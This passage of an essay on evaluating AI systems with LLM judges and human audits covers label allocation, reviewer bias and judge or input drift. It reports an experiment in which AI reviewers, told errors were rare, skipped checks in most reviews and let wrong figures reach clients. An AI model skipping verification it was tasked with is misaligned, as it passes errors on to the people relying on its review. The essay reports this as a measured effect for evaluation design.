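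An evaluator has a different aim, since a stored output does no harm while it waits, but can still lower the recorded audit probability towards its floor as the queue grows. Hiring reviewers will then also increase the number of review requests. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) describes a similar effect in automated workflows that can ask experts for help. Past requests depended on the old number of experts, so they may not predict demand after the team grows.

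### A second label or a new case

Reviewers often disagree, which raises the question of whether to get a second opinion on the same output or a first opinion on another. Let B be the between-case variance, meaning how much the average label that many reviewers would give varies from case to case. Let W be the within-case variance, which measures how much reviewers differ on the same case. If n cases get r independent labels each, the variance of the overall mean is

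(B + W/r)/n.

With a fixed total of L = n × r labels, this equals (rB + W)/L, which is smallest when r is 1. An extra label averages out the reviewers' differences equally well on a new case or one already labeled, but only a label on a new case also averages out the differences between cases.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) provides realistic numbers. For a literature review, two people decided independently whether each paper was eligible, and they agreed on 92.5% of the papers. For yes/no labels, the chance of disagreement is 2W, so W is about 0.037. The chance-corrected agreement of 0.85 implies that the total variance is about 0.25, which leaves 0.213 for B. With 200 labels, one label on each of 200 papers gives a standard error of 0.035, and two labels on each of 100 papers give 0.048. Getting down to 0.035 with double labels would take about 370 labels. (A language model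 had helped with the first pass, so the two people may have agreed more than they would have without it.)

Labeling new cases is better than double labeling even when reviewers disagree far more than the cases differ. If W is 0.15 and B is only 0.05, double labeling still has a 25% higher variance for the same number of labels. For the corrected score, too, raising the audit probability and collecting one label per audited output is always at least as good as auditing fewer outputs twice.

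Second labels become useful when there are no unreviewed outputs left. Suppose every output gets reviewed, a label costs c_Y, and a new output costs c_F to produce and judge. Two labels per output are then better than one when W/B, the ratio of reviewers' differences to differences between cases, is greater than 2c_Y/c_F. If a label costs 20 units and a new output costs 1, reviewers' differences must be more than 40 times as large as the differences between cases. If an agent's output costs 100 units because it takes hours of computing, the threshold falls to 0.4. A small random set of double labels is also worth having in any evaluation, because the evaluator can't estimate W without it.

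The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, but some reviewers are stricter than others on every case. If reviewers' average strictness has a standard deviation of 0.05 and only three people share the work, these differences add a standard error of 0.029 to a system's mean, however many cases they read. The evaluator can remove this error from the comparison by giving each reviewer the same share of every system's outputs.

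An evaluator who has to estimate a separate average for each of many tasks must decide how many labels each task gets. Ye and colleagues tested a method for this on the 68 survey questions mentioned earlier, each answered by many people with varying answers. The method starts with no information about which questions are hard, and at each step it collects an answer to the question where the expected gain, with an allowance for uncertainty, is largest. Splitting the labels equally produced a mean squared error 10 to 12% above that of an ideal allocation, and their method reduced this excess to 2 to 6%. It also did better than running a pilot study and then fixing the allocation. When the questions were about equally hard, an equal split was close to ideal.

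### Mistakes that reviewers share

The corrected score estimates the average label reviewers would give, so any mistake they make consistently stays in the result. This can change the ranking if they make the mistake more often for one system than for another. Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and system B 75%. Reviewers accept 30% of A's wrong answers, which are fluent, but only 5% of B's. A will then score 79% and B 76%, even if people review every output.

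Showing reviewers the judge score can bring the judge's bias back into the labels. If a reviewer who would have given the label Y moves a fraction a of the way towards the judge score F, the corrected score averages Y + a(F − Y). With a = 0.3, 30% of the judge's bias remains. The residuals also shrink by 30%, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is and the intervals too narrow. A reviewer who drafts the assessment with a language model may cause the same problem without seeing the score. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) reports that scientific peer reviewers increasingly use AI this way, and warns that repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence.

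Reviewers' expectations can also affect how carefully they check. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked client briefs, about 30% of which contained an error. When told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told that only 3% had errors, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure all 20 times they looked up a line that exposed it. People may react less strongly than these models did, but the result is a reason not to tell reviewers how likely the judge rated an output to be wrong.

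Each of these faults needs its own safeguard.

| Fault | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels move towards the judge score | Hide the score until the label is final | The reviewer may consult a similar model |
| Reviewers expect a fault in every case they receive | Mix in random cases and don't say why any case was sent | If faults become rare in the queue, reviewers may check less |
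| Fluent wrong answers pass | Require a check against the source | Some claims have no source to check |

Random cases can count towards the average as long as the recorded audit probability covers both ways an output could have reached the reviewer. Hiding the score or adding random cases doesn't help with fluent errors, because the output itself misleads the reviewer.

The evaluator can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting outputs with known errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes reporting how often reviewers accept a machine's errors and how often they "correct" right answers, but does not measure either. The evaluator could use such rates to adjust the comparison above. If reviewers never reject a right answer, A's true accuracy is (0.79 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.70. The planted errors have to be as convincing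 as the system's own, and each system needs its own set.

A second opinion helps only if the second reviewer doesn't make the same mistake. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors independently will both miss 4%, but if they both miss the same errors, they will still miss 20%. *JABER* (2026) is designed for such shared bias. Its method starts from an existing label and decides whether to accept it, request another judgment to check it, or have the case labeled again.

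Many teams recheck a human label only when the judge disagrees with it, which finds real mistakes but misses those the judge shares. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), language models flagged studies that people had wrongly screened, and the paper recommends using them for such double checks. But suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of cases, and the judge makes the same mistake on half of those. Perfect rechecks of every disagreement would cut the label error rate to 5%, and the judge would be marked correct on every remaining error. Rechecking a random share of the agreements as well would reveal such errors.

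### When the judge or the inputs change

In the November version, Ao and colleagues assume that the judge, the systems and the mix of cases stay the same, and say that changing any of them requires a new evaluation. This is stricter than necessary for the corrected score when only the judge changes. If a provider updates the judge model halfway through, each corrected score still equals the human label on average, because the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the judge. The old labels and their recorded audit probabilities remain usable.

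The audit rule, however, may now send reviewers to the wrong outputs. Suppose the old judge's typical error was 0.5 on one half of the outputs and 0.2 on the other, and the evaluator set audit probabilities of 14.3% and 5.7% accordingly. If the update swaps these errors, the audit term of the variance rises from 1.23 to 2.33, whereas uniform auditing would give 1.45. The estimate is still unbiased but needs many more outputs to reach the same precision. It is therefore sensible to return to uniform auditing after an update until there are enough new labels to estimate the errors again. Rescoring all the stored outputs with the new judge costs little, and the new scores can replace the old ones in the corrected score if the decision to switch didn't depend on the labels.

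The evaluator can notice an unannounced change by tracking the average residual for each type of case, weighting each label by 1/π. If a type gets 100 uniformly sampled labels a week and its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the weekly average has a standard error of 0.03, so a shift of 0.1 would usually show up within a week. The residual also moves when the reviewers or their instructions change, which is more serious because the earlier labels then measure something different. The evaluator can check whether the reviewing has changed by having the new reviewers relabel some old cases.

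When the inputs shift, each corrected score stays valid for the time when its case arrived, but the average may no longer be useful. In the earlier example, system 1 scored 0.90 on refund requests and 0.60 on technical questions, while system 2 scored 0.85 and 0.75. If refunds fall from 80% of the cases to 50%, the better system changes from system 1 to system 2.

| Cases | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
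| Before, 80% refunds | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After, 50% refunds | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Equal numbers from both periods | 0.795 | 0.815 |

The last row describes a mix of requests that existed in neither period. Testing the systems at different times makes the comparison worse. If the evaluator tested system 1 only before the shift and system 2 only after it, system 1 would appear to lead by 0.04, although it is 0.05 worse on current requests. Running all the systems on the same cases prevents this. If each system still performs as well as before on each type of request, the evaluator can also keep the old labels and recalculate both averages using each type's current share of requests. That doesn't work if the refund requests have become harder.

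*CARE* (2026), which describes a way to improve customer-service agents already in use, treats the failure rate in live traffic only as a warning signal and compares new versions on a fixed set of cases. Using the same cases makes the comparison fair, but they gradually stop resembling what customers ask. The evaluator therefore has to replace the set from time to time and run every version still under consideration on the new cases.
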